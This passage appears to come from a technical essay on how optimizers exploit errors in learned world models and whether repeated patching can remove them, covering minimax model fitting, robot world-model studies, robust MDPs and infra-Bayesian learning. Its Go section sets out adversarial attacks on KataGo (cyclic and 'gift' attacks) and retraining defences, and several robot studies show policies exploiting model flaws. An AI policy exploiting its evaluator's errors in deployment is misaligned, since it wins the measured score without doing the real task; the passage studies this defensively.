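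This depends on the policies ignoring the screen. A robot might instead run when the top-left pixel is white and walk when it is black. In the model the pixel is always black, so the robot always walks and earns 60. In reality it runs half the time and earns 53.5 if running has a fall rate of 0.01. A reward for looking at white pixels would cause a similar problem, so the model is harmless only for a particular set of policies and rewards.

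Voloshin and colleagues give a case in which what the models leave out affects the values but not the choice of controller. The true system is linear with random noise, the cost is quadratic, and no model in the family includes noise. For a single control input, maximum likelihood still finds the right linear rule, and the best controller in that model is also the best in the true system.

The line-following robot shows why. Its distance from the line follows next x = x + 0.5u, now with a random disturbance of about 1 cm added at each step. The cost of a step is x², γ is 0.99, and the robot starts 10 cm from the line. For every steering rule u = −kx with a finite cost, the true cost is 1.99 times the cost in the noise-free model. The model therefore predicts about half the true cost for each of these rules, but it ranks them correctly because multiplying every cost by the same positive number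 doesn't change their order.

The best-in-family model also depends on what the engineers use it for. For the rule u = −2x, the noise-free model predicts a cost of 100 when the real cost is 199. Changing the 0.5 in the model to 0.146 gives the right cost for that one rule. But the best steering rule in the changed model is about u = −6.9x, which in reality multiplies the robot's distance from the line by 2.4 at every step. Voloshin and colleagues found the same conflict in a simulated system of this type. When the model family was rich enough, their criterion for evaluating a given controller chose a model that wasn't the right one for designing a new one.

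### Fitting the model against its worst policy

These cases suggest choosing the model by how wrong it is about the values of policies. Maximum likelihood instead spends a family's limited accuracy on whatever is common in the data. Dann, Mansour and Mohri propose to pick the model that minimizes

max over policies π of |value of π in reality − value of π in the model|.

They treat this as a game in which one player chooses the model and the other looks for the policy with the largest gap. If the first player reduces the largest gap to ε, no policy considered has an exploit larger than ε.

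In a misspecified family, this changes which member is selected. Suppose the true fall rate is 3/4 in a tenth of the rounds and 1/4 in the others, and the family allows only one rate. Maximum likelihood picks the mean, 0.30, which has an average error of 0.09. The median, 0.25, has an average error of only 0.05. Dann and colleagues use a sequence like this to prove that likelihood fitting can do worse than a method that minimizes the error in the probabilities directly. They note that the disadvantage disappears when the data come from one fixed distribution that the family contains.

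Even the minimax choice can be useless for planning. For the tray robot, whose payoff at speed a is a − a², the straight line with the smallest worst-case error is flat at 0.125. It is wrong by at most 0.125 and leaves no exploit, but it predicts the same payoff for every speed. The optimizer can therefore return any speed, and the robot's actual payoff can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25.

The paper's first theorem shows what repeated play achieves. In each round an adversary picks a policy, and the model player, which knows the earlier rounds, picks a model. Its loss is the total discounted log loss along the policy's path. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average value gap over T rounds is at most

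γ/(1 − γ)^(3/2) × √(½(L + regret/T)),

where L is the average loss of the single model that fits all the rounds best. With a no-regret method the second term vanishes and L remains.

Dann and colleagues describe L as the family's approximation error, but their definition also includes the randomness of the outcomes, which no model can remove. The original robot's true fall rate of 0.01 is in the family, and the policy that always runs has a loss of 2.8 under a perfect model. The bound is then about 1,170, although no value exceeds 100 and the real gap is zero. They subtract the randomness at an intermediate step of their proof, then drop the subtraction to simplify the result. Keeping it turns L into a KL divergence, which is zero in a realizable problem and stays positive in a misspecified one, much like Ross and Bagnell's error floor. For the policy that always runs on the half-wet floor,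 this tighter bound is still about 415, which is again too large to be informative.

### Turning the search for exploits into a learning problem

Checking every policy is impractical, so Dann and colleagues replace the policy player with a critic, a function (usually a neural network) that learns to score real transitions higher than simulated ones. The model then learns to close the gap in scores. The guarantee again depends on coverage, because it multiplies the remaining error by a ratio much like Ross and Bagnell's c.

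The paper acknowledges that this substitution gives up some of the focus on what policies could exploit. The substitution also weakens the paper's television argument, which says that the minimax solution, for instance with a critic, would ignore the static and fit the relevant dynamics perfectly. That follows when the objective is the value gap. But one version of the critic measures the share of probability on wrong next states. By that measure, a model with a black screen already has nearly the maximum error, so getting the robot's movements right would barely lower it.

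To decide where to collect data, they define a second decision problem with the same states, actions and true dynamics. The reward for each step is the model's error there. They measure this error by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. Their theorem says that, for every policy,

value gap ≤ γ × L_v × (total discounted error along the policy's path),

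where L_v limits how quickly values change from one state to a nearby one. The largest value gap is therefore at most γL_v times the best score in the error-seeking problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for that score.

The paper calls this a duality, but the theorem gives only an upper bound, so the policy that accumulates the most error may not be the one with the largest value gap. If the television stood in one corner, an error-seeking robot whose model can't represent static would have a reason to stay there, though nothing it found would improve a decision. The paper's experiments add the task's own reward to the error reward to keep the search near situations a competent robot would visit.

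The algorithm alternates between training the critic, refitting the model and collecting data where the critic finds large errors. A convergence theorem covers an idealized version that penalizes data distributions far from a reference distribution. If both players use no-regret methods, the averages of their choices approach an equilibrium, and after T rounds their distance from it is at most the sum of the two regrets divided by T.

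If the family is misspecified, the loop may converge to a model that still has errors at that equilibrium, balanced as well as the family and the penalty allow. The proof also requires that averaging two models gives another model in the family, and that both players' regret vanishes. Neural networks trained by gradient descent are not guaranteed to meet either condition.

### What the experiments compared

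Dann and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a small navigation task, where a wall divides a plane and strong wind blows through the wall's only gap. The initial data hardly covered the gap. The critic found the model's errors there, the next rounds of data concentrated on the gap, and the final model reproduced the wind.

They then tested prediction on five simulated systems, from a pendulum with 3 state variables to a running robot with 23. The initial data underrepresented the sensitive regions, such as ground contacts and joint limits, where the dynamics change abruptly. In those regions, the algorithm's prediction error was 1.55 to 2.20 times lower than that of a model fitted by maximum likelihood. Its overall error was 1.35 to 1.73 times lower in four of the systems. For the pendulum, its overall error was higher (0.076 versus 0.055), while its error in the sensitive regions was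 lower (0.081 versus 0.178). A limited model family has to trade overall accuracy against accuracy in the sensitive regions, although five training runs per system can't show how general this is.

The maximum-likelihood model in this comparison was trained only on the biased initial data, while the algorithm could collect new data in the neglected regions. Any method that collected data there might have closed part of the gap, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the minimax objective.

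A further experiment gave both methods a million steps in the real environment, which was also a simulator. The baseline collected its data with a policy trained to earn reward. The researchers then trained a new policy entirely inside each finished model and ran it in the real environment. On four tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, controlling a pendulum and reaching with an arm), the new method's policies came close to the best possible return. The baseline's policies failed on every task except balancing the pole.

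In this implementation, the critic was used to decide where to collect data. The finished model was a second model, fitted to those data by log loss, the usual criterion, and not by the minimax game. The improvement on these tasks therefore came mostly from the choice of data, so the experiment supports searching for the model's errors more than it supports a new way of fitting.

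## What have repeated rounds of patching achieved in practice?

Ross and Bagnell used a simulated helicopter and Dann and colleagues used simulated robots, so both tested against a simulator instead of the real world. In 2026 several teams ran the loop on physical robots, using world models that predict video. The loop removed exploits the teams had found, and the repaired models were good enough to train working policies. These experiments give much less evidence about whether a different optimizer would find new exploits, and the best evidence on that question comes from the game of Go.

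### Seven rounds on a humanoid robot

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained policies from scratch inside learned world models, then ran them on real robots without further training. A robot arm had to push a T-shaped block into a set position, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a soccer goal, and a humanoid had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. The humanoid's world model is a 1.4-billion-parameter network that generates the next camera images from past images and the robot's commands.

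The team first recorded 16.5 hours of varied, unstructured movement on the humanoid and fitted the model to it. To find the model's errors, a person wearing a virtual reality headset explored it and noted where its predictions were poor, and reinforcement learning searched for policies with a high predicted reward. In the model, one policy moved the hand into a lifting pose, and the box teleported into its grasp. Another kept the hand at a distance, and the box moved toward it. The team ran these policies on the real robot and added the recordings to the data.

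They did this seven times, adding about 11 minutes of recordings in the first round, then 33, 44, 48, 60, 43 and 26. After each round they took the model fitted to the original 16.5 hours and trained it further on all the data collected so far. The patches supplied 4.4 of the final 20.9 hours. The amount added per round fell after the fifth, but it measures how much data the team collected, not how many exploits the search found.

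In before-and-after images of the two exploits, the patched model no longer moves the box without contact. The success rates on the real robots, out of ten attempts each, were as follows.

| Method | Arm, T-shaped block | Four-legged robot, cube | Humanoid, box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amigo and colleagues' method | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Imitating demonstrations | not run | 6 | 7 |
| PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in the same world model | 1 | 4 | 1 |
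| Their method with only a small world model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The imitating policy had an easier test with the cube, because the cube only had to reach the area in front of the goal. On the humanoid, 8 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true success rate from 44% to 97%, so the lead over imitation could be due to chance.

The table has no row for a policy trained in the unpatched humanoid model, so it doesn't show how much the seven rounds contributed. It does show that a policy trained in the patched model usually works, which comes close to agreement. The team did not test the final model with a stronger optimizer or on tasks outside the lab. PPO's failures can't substitute for those tests, because a policy may fail on the robot either because of errors in the model or because it learned badly inside the model.

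The search was also narrow. Episodes started from recorded scenes and lasted 64 steps (6.4 seconds), and the policy could change each joint's target by at most 0.02 radians per step. An optimizer with longer episodes or faster movements could reach situations that the 20.9 hours don't cover.

The last row suggests that the model family matters too. The small network's predictions were further from the real video, and they varied little when repeated, even when they were wrong. Amigo and colleagues call the network "confidently wrong". It may be unable to represent the dynamics well enough, or it may have needed more or different training.

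### False successes before and after a patch

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked with a policy that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Its tasks included stacking blocks, scooping snacks into a bowl and erasing marks from a whiteboard. In each of two rounds, the team ran the policy 50 times per kind of task, refitted a video model to the recordings, and used it to generate 500 imagined attempts per task. They then trained the policy on the successful attempts, both real and imagined. Its success rate ended 39.2 percentage points above the starting policy's, and they attribute 11.6 of those points to the imagined attempts.

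They tested the model by replaying in it the recorded movements from 50 clips in which the robot touched an object, then comparing each predicted outcome with the real one.

| Data used to refit the model | Real successes predicted as successes | Real failures predicted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
| Demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

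The model fitted only to demonstrations, which contained few failures, predicted success for more than half of the attempts that failed. Adding the policy's own attempts to the training data nearly removed this error, but the model then predicted failure for two more successful attempts than before.

Showing one failure in 20 as a success can still matter. If the policy succeeds at a hard task in 10 of 100 attempts, a model with the error rates in the second row would correctly show about 9 of those successes, but it would also show 4 or 5 of the 90 failures as successes. About a third of its predicted successes would be false. The clips also came from recorded behaviour, whereas an optimizer that maximizes predicted success would push the policy towards false successes. Guo and colleagues avoided some of this pressure by only imitating successful attempts instead of searching for the highest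 score.

In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning inside a world model. After the first round, a policy meant to push a cube into a dustpan had learned to exploit the model by moving in front of the cube, a movement whose result the model predicted badly. They added recordings of the new policy to the data, refitted the model and trained again from the original policy. The second policy pushed more precisely. The team tested each policy 30 times on the real robot.

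| Task | Original policy | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup on a plate | 4 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Pushing a cube into a dustpan | 8 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

The policy thus improved in the first round even though it was exploiting the model. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports something similar. In several training runs the policy partly collapsed into exploiting false predictions, but real performance could still improve as long as those errors did not dominate the training. In *WorldSample* (2026), a loop of this kind reached an average success rate of 82% on five real tasks, compared with 56% for a method that learned on the robot without a world model. These success rates measure how useful a model is for training, and they can rise while exploits remain.

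### Repairing a model from judgements

Running an exploit on a real robot can be slow or dangerous. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people pairs of predicted transitions and asking which looks more realistic. People can often see that a prediction is wrong, for instance when an object passes through a wall, even if they can't demonstrate the right behaviour. The question has to be about realism, because a person asked which of two robots did better at a maze might prefer the one that walked through a wall.

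The method starts from a fitted model and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate where the model is uncertain by comparing the predictions of three copies trained separately.
2. Pick starting states, favouring those where the copies disagree most, and generate several predictions of the next state.
3. Ask a judge which prediction is most realistic, and pair it with each of the others.
4. Refit the model so that it gives the preferred predictions a higher probability.

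If the model gives two next states the probabilities q₁ and q₂, the method takes the chance that the judge prefers the first to be

q₁ / (q₁ + q₂).

In the experiments, the judge was a program that knew the true dynamics and always chose the prediction closer to the real next state. On small mazes, 1,600 of these judgements over three rounds produced the following shares of correctly predicted transitions.

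| Maze size | Before repair | States chosen at random | States chosen by RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Choosing which states to ask about also preserved what the model had already learned correctly. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 judgements about randomly chosen states made the fitted model worse, while the same number about uncertain states improved it. But on two simple control tasks with continuous states, choosing states at random worked better when each question compared only two predictions.

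Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed around a million judgements about random states to train a model from scratch to the same error as one fitted to 1,000 real transitions. They did not optimize any policy in the repaired models, so their experiments measure prediction error but not how much exploitation remained. In the largest maze, about 5% of the predicted transitions were still wrong, and a single missing wall on the way to the goal is enough for an exploit.

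The method assumes that judges can see the error. They would notice a teleporting box, but if the model predicts that the warehouse robot never falls when it runs, each prediction looks plausible, because the real robot stays upright 99 times out of 100. By the formula above, the model learns the true fall rate of 0.01 only if judges prefer the upright robot in 99% of comparisons. A judge who always calls the upright robot more realistic would push the predicted fall rate towards zero, which brings back the exploit of always running.

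RENEW also relies on disagreement between copies of the model, which is a sign of missing data. On the half-wet floor, three copies that each use a single fall rate would make the same error, so there would be no disagreement to prompt a query.

### Go programs and their attackers

A Go program has a perfect model of the dynamics because the rules are known exactly. It learns an evaluation, which is a neural network's estimate of who is winning and which moves are promising. The program then searches ahead from the current position, and programmers measure the amount of search in visits per move. An opponent can exploit errors in the evaluation by steering the game into positions that the network misjudges. Retraining the network on those games corresponds to patching a world model.

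*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In the cyclic attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small enemy group and fails to detect that the ring itself is about to be captured. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat the attacker. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding cyclic positions to its training, and the retrained program became immune to the original attacker. After further training, the attacker won 47% of its games.

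Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each defended program. The first defence was KataGo's own continued training on cyclic positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training the program. The third replaced the program's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. One figure in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's account of the work.

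| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
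| After nine rounds | cyclic, from a separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 search visits per move. In the gift attack, it gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training the attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

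### Testing with a fresh attacker

In each of the experiment's nine rounds, the program trained until its win rate stopped improving, playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained until it won most of its games or ran out of its computing budget. With at least 16 visits, each new version of the program typically beat all the attackers it had trained against. The final version lost only a few percent of its games to them.

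The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against the versions they were meant to beat, but the ninth, which had trained for longer, beat every version, including those three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the weaker attackers had got stuck during training. An engineer who had stopped after one of the weaker attackers might have mistaken the optimizer's failure for a sign that the exploits were running out.

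The 2025 paper *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* describes an attacker that learned which inputs to alter to make a neural network fail at correcting errors in quantum computers. After one round of retraining the network, the original attacker's successes at the weak spot it had exploited most fell by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A new attacker, trained from scratch against the repaired network, then found a different weak spot, which accounted for most of its successes.

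The number of exploits did not reach zero against a fresh optimizer in any of these experiments. The robot studies come closest to a good outcome, but they report whether the next policy worked, which is an easier test than searching for remaining exploits.

### Too little data or the wrong network?

The Go results could mean that no network in the family evaluates positions well enough, or that one does and training has not found it. The family is almost certainly misspecified in the strict sense, since a network with the exact evaluation would play perfectly without any search. But patching could still succeed if some network in the family is accurate enough that no attack reliably beats it.

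KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge groups of stones by a local rule that fails on large groups. A comment under the earlier post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* raised the same possibility and compared retraining to "squeezing a balloon", with the weakness moving elsewhere each time. That would resemble the tray robot's straight line. The vision transformer was meant to test this idea, but it also lost to cyclic attacks, so a comment under the forum version of *Beyond the Board* withdrew the suggestion about convolutions. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

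They suspect the training method instead. A program that learns by playing against itself meets only the positions that its own style of play produces, so it may lack the data to learn that its rings are vulnerable. The nine-round experiment gives this explanation some support, because the final program still beat all the earlier attackers. Its errors did not return to places where earlier patches had removed them, as the tray robot's errors did, but its training data still included games from all the earlier rounds.

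But the program learned little from each patch. The cyclic attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People find all the variants about equally easy to handle, but the program had to learn them almost one at a time. This can happen in a realizable family too, as with the wall of 1,000 doors. A long series of new exploits is therefore weak evidence of misspecification.

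The computation needed to find the next exploit may be more informative. If the program only lacks data, that amount should keep rising with each round. If the model family has an error floor that still allows winning attacks, the amount should eventually level off. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* considers it plausible that much more retraining could make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computation. After nine rounds, the evidence was mixed. When the program used 256 visits, a separate attacker won more than 60% of its games after about 500 days of computation on a single graphics processor, less than the original attacker had needed to learn to beat the undefended program. At 4,096 visits, the same attacker stopped improving at a 4% win rate, while the original had reached 97%.

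## Can patching end if the family only roughly contains the truth?

A guarantee that patching ends can rest on a weaker condition than having the exact true dynamics in the model family. For example, patching KataGo could succeed without a perfect evaluation of every position. Engineers can weaken the condition by changing the model, the planner, or what they do when those turn out to be wrong.

### A model that gives a range

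A set-valued model gives a range of possible outcomes or probabilities and is correct if the true one falls within the range. Suppose the engineers know only that each running step topples the warehouse robot with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05, whatever happened on earlier steps. The risk of a fall within ten steps then lies between 1 − 0.99¹⁰, about 0.10, and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 0.40, even if the probability changes from step to step.

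If the engineers know only each step's average risk over all trips, the limits on the ten-step risk are much wider. The dangerous steps might all fall on the same trips or all on different ones, so the risk could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.50.

No single fall rate is right everywhere on the half-wet floor, but the range from 0 to 0.02 contains the true rate for every tile and any mix of tiles, so the risk of falling within ten steps is at most 0.18.

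Planning with such ranges is the subject of robust Markov decision processes. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, attaches a set P(s, a) of possible transition probabilities to every state s and action a. The value of a policy is the lowest average reward it could earn under any of them, and the best worst-case value V satisfies

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [reward + γ × average of V(next state)].

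*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game against an adversary, usually called nature, who picks the worst probabilities in the set. Against the running robot, nature always picks 0.05.

| Discount factor | Value of always running | Value of always walking | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.9 to 9.2 | 6 | run |
| 0.95 | 10.3 to 16.8 | 12 | walk |
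| 0.99 | 16.8 to 50.3 | 60 | walk |

In the first and last rows, the same choice is best for every fall rate in the range, so the engineers don't need to identify the true rate. In the middle row, walking is the safer choice, but the robot could lose up to 4.8 by walking.

If the sets contain the truth, every policy earns at least its worst-case value in reality, however hard an optimizer searched to find it. Voloshin and colleagues split the loss from a wrong model into three parts, and this guarantee removes the third, which comes from overrating the chosen policy.

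The planner can still miss a good plan. If the robot can see the tiles and γ is 0.99, running only on dry tiles is worth 80. With a range of 0 to 0.02 on every tile, the worst-case value of running this way is 40.2, so the planner chooses walking, which is worth 60. By the ranking definition, this pair is an exploit with a gap of almost 20. But the robot earns what the model predicted, so no trial ever contradicts the model.

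Iyengar finds that for suitable sets, robust planning takes only modestly more computation than ordinary planning. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) gives a robust algorithm with the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary algorithm. According to Suilen and colleagues, the model checkers PRISM and Storm already include robust planning methods.

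These methods rely on rectangularity, which means that nature's choice for one state and action doesn't limit its choices elsewhere. That can make a model needlessly pessimistic. Suppose exactly one of two aisles is open, and nobody knows which. A robot that tosses a coin to pick an aisle gets through half the time. If the model has a separate uncertainty set for each aisle, nature can close both, and the guarantee drops to zero. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses an example of this form, with two actions that reach a good state with probabilities p and 1 − p. A weaker kind of rectangularity lets the probabilities of different actions in one state depend on each other, which preserves the coin toss's guarantee of one half, provided nature can't see the result before choosing.

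### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

Iyengar builds the sets from data. For each state and action, the set contains every distribution whose KL divergence from the observed frequencies is below a limit proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. If the robot falls ten times in a thousand running steps, the 95% set contains fall rates from about 0.0045 to 0.017. After 100,000 steps with a thousand falls, it contains rates from about 0.0094 to 0.0106.

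On the half-wet floor, an even mix of tiles typically produces those same counts, and both sets exclude the real rates, 0 and 0.02. A confidence region accounts for limited data, but it assumes that the family contains the truth. If the family is misspecified, the region shrinks around the best model in the family as data accumulate, so the worst-case guarantee becomes less trustworthy.

Engineers can improve the range by measuring the fall rate separately under many conditions and using a range that covers every result. That range holds for conditions similar to the ones they measured, but if someone spills oil on the floor, the real fall rate may lie outside it.

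A wider range of fall rates is more likely to contain the true rate, but it supports fewer guarantees. To certify that the ten-step risk is below 0.2, the engineers need a fall rate of at most 0.022 per step, so a range of 0.01 to 0.05 is too wide to show whether the risk is that low. Over a hundred steps, the same range allows any risk from 0.63 to 0.99.

Suppose the engineers patch the model by widening its range by at least 0.01 whenever the true value falls outside it. If the range starts at 0.01 to 0.05, they can do this at most 96 times, because by then it would cover everything from 0 to 1. Patching therefore has to end, but it may end with a model that is always correct and certifies only plans that never run.

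### Learning which range is right

So far the engineers have chosen the range themselves. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) distinguishes problems where the learner knows the set of possible distributions from problems where it has to learn the set.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies the second kind. Each model in the family assigns every decision a convex set of distributions over outcomes, meaning one that includes all mixtures of its members. A model is true if the real distribution always lies in its set, whatever has happened before. Several models can be true at once.

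Their work is part of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses can't include an exact description of their environment. Vanessa Kosoy developed it with a co-author who writes as Diffractor. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* proposes that such agents learn a property of the environment instead of the whole environment. For example, every other bit in a sequence might be 0. The remaining bits may follow a rule too complicated for any hypothesis to describe, but the set of all distributions with that property is still a true hypothesis, and it predicts half of the bits perfectly.

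In Appel and Kosoy's theory, regret is the total amount by which the learner falls short of the best worst-case value under a true model. Suppose that two models of the half-wet floor are true, one with a range of 0 to 0.02 and the other with a range of 0 to 0.05. With γ = 0.95, walking is worth 12, while running has a worst-case value of 14.5 in the first model and 10.3 in the second, so running is better only in the first. A learner with low regret against every model must earn about 14.5 per trip or more in the long run, because its guarantee comes from the most favourable true model.

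For tasks with H steps, S states and A actions, they prove that regret after T trips is at most of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithms, so the average shortfall per trip shrinks to zero. With ten steps, ten states and two actions, the average falls below 1 after about 200,000 trips, ignoring constants, compared with 20 million under the best earlier bound. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve a similar bound.

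The usual patch, refitting to all the data, can fail here. Suppose running has a fall rate of 0.01 for the first thousand steps and 0.05 for the next thousand. A model that predicts the average so far understates the fall rate by 0.028 on average during the second thousand. Appel and Kosoy note that with set-valued models, a predictor can be accurate by their measure and still too optimistic, and that its total overestimate can grow in proportion to time if it averages past outcomes. Their own predictor imitates a prediction market instead.

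Updating a set on new evidence also takes care. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, the learner sees a fair coin land and then calls heads or tails. In one possible world, a correct call gets a reward of 1 and a wrong call gets 0. In the other, either call gets 0.5 after tails, but after heads, calling tails gets 1 and calling heads gets 0. For a learner that doesn't randomize, always calling tails guarantees an average reward of 0.5, while always calling the side that landed guarantees only 0.25. But if the learner sees heads and then ignores what would have happened after tails, both calls have a worst case of 0 and look equally good. To stick to the better plan, the learner has to remember the reward it would have received in each world if the coin had landed tails.

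Worst-case planning need not make the learner extremely timid. Almost any plan could end in disaster in some imaginable world, but the learner considers the worst case only within each hypothesis, and it can learn from experience that a narrower hypothesis is true. According to *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), a bet that pays 100 if an event happens is worth 100 times the event's lowest possible probability, so the agent will pay more for the bet if a narrower range raises that minimum.

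Some model in the family still has to be true. This is much easier to satisfy when models give ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, but the only true models in the family may have ranges too wide to be useful.

### Staying where the models agree

Engineers who keep ordinary models can instead forbid plans that go where the models are unreliable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes one such method, MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in 2020. It replaces transitions with high uncertainty by a jump to an absorbing state, one that the robot can never leave. With an ensemble, meaning several copies of the model, the procedure is as follows:

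1. Fit the copies to the same data, each from a different random starting point.
2. Mark a state-action pair as unknown if the copies' predictions differ by more than a threshold.
3. In the planning model, send the robot from every unknown pair to an absorbing state with no further reward.
4. Find the best policy in that model.

The family no longer has to be accurate everywhere, only wherever the copies agree. Suppose their error on the known pairs is small enough for the simulation lemma to limit the error in any value to B. The chosen policy then earns at least its predicted value minus B. Compared with any other policy, it loses at most

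2B + h × (discounted chance that the other policy enters an unknown pair),

where h is the effective horizon and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The second term can be large. If the robot has data on the main aisle but none on the better yard route, pessimistic planning keeps it on the main aisle forever, whereas optimistic planning would have sent it to the yard. Pessimism can therefore end patching immediately, because the robot never collects data that could surprise the engineers.

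The guarantee fails if the copies agree on something false. Suppose several engineers use least squares to fit a straight line to the same data on the tray robot's payoff. They all get the same line, so the disagreement is zero at every speed, including speeds where the line is wrong by 0.125.

The same happens with random outcomes. On the half-wet floor, if each copy fits a single fall rate to its own random sample of 10,000 running steps, the estimates typically differ by about 0.001, but the error on wet tiles is 0.01. With a million steps per copy, the estimates differ by about 0.0001 and the error is still 0.01, so disagreement between the copies doesn't reveal the error floor.

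An optimizer can make this worse. If it may go only where the copies agree, the only errors in its favor that it can still find are the ones the copies share. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the copies different structures, such as letting one have separate fall rates for wet and dry tiles. That copy would soon disagree with the others, but only because somebody had already thought that wetness might matter.

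### Limiting what the planner may try

A problem that is misspecified overall may be realizable in a small part of the world. If the engineers confine the robot to dry tiles, for example, a single fall rate is enough.

The engineers can also move the permitted region as they learn. The tray robot failed because they fitted one line to speeds from 0 to 1. Suppose they instead permit only a window of width 0.2, measure the payoff at both ends and draw a line through the two points. The robot takes the speed with the highest predicted payoff, and the engineers then centre the next window on that speed.

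| Round | Permitted speeds | Payoff at each end | Speed chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 and 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.09 and 0.21 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.16 and 0.24 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.21 and 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.24 and 0.24 | any |

By the fifth round the line is flat, but every permitted speed earns at least 0.24, within 0.01 of the best payoff. With the same family, the robot stayed at zero payoff when the planner could choose any speed. A narrower window would bring the robot closer to the best speed but take more rounds. But if the payoff had two peaks, the window could stop at the lower one, where the engineers would see no misfit.

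When the list of permitted policies is short, the engineers can test each one on the real system and don't need a model. If each trial's return lies between 0 and 1, about 1,700 trials per policy are enough to give 99% confidence that the estimated values of 20 policies are all within 0.05 of the true values. A thousand policies need about 2,400 trials each, or 2.4 million in total. This works only for systems that can survive the trials, and only for policies on the list.

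Voloshin and colleagues show that a model can be good enough to evaluate a single policy even if its next-state probabilities are wrong. Their criterion compares the average value of the next states under the model with the average value of the real next states, weighted by how often the policy visits each situation. The family doesn't have to contain the truth, but the functions that the criterion uses as weights and values must include the right ones for that policy. Otherwise, the error bound has an extra term that depends on the true dynamics, which the engineers don't know.

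Engineers can also accept small errors and keep the planner within the safe horizon, which limits the size of any reversal even in a misspecified family. But this can change the task instead of solving it, as with the robot that preferred to run when it planned only ten steps ahead.

### Enlarging the family when the fit stays poor

An error that levels off as data accumulate is evidence that the family is misspecified. This is easy to see in a deterministic system like the tray robot, but when outcomes are random, the engineers have to look for patterns that would be coincidences if the model were right. Suppose the robot falls ten times on the half-wet floor, always on wet tiles. If the fall rate were the same across the whole floor, the chance of all ten falls being on wet tiles would be 1 in 1,024. The engineers can then add a second fall rate.

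Overall averages can hide a misfit, as they did for the monopolist. Once his prices settle into their long-run mix, his line predicts sales of 33.3 at the low price, where he sells 34, and 6.7 at the high price, where he sells 2. Checking each price separately would show that the line is wrong, no matter how long he waits.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives two examples of a learner who assumes that every toss of a coin has the same unknown chance of heads. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the estimate settles at 1/2. If there is one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the estimate keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't appear in the next run.

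Suppose the learner now lets the chance of heads depend on the previous toss. The enlarged family contains the first sequence exactly. It doesn't contain the second, because no model in it predicts when the runs end. But the second sequence changes sides only nine times in its first 1,023 tosses, so a model that predicts each toss will repeat the last one is wrong nine times. The share of errors shrinks towards zero as the runs get longer, even though the family is still misspecified.

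Engineers could avoid repeated enlargements by starting with a very large family, but that would take too much data. The guarantee for the 100-state table needs about a billion samples. Starting small saves data but leaves the number of enlargements open. If the truth enters the family at the tenth enlargement, the engineers need ten, plus any prompted by false alarms, and the usual arguments for realizable problems apply from then on. They don't know in advance that they will need ten, and a good fit after the ninth doesn't show whether they need another.

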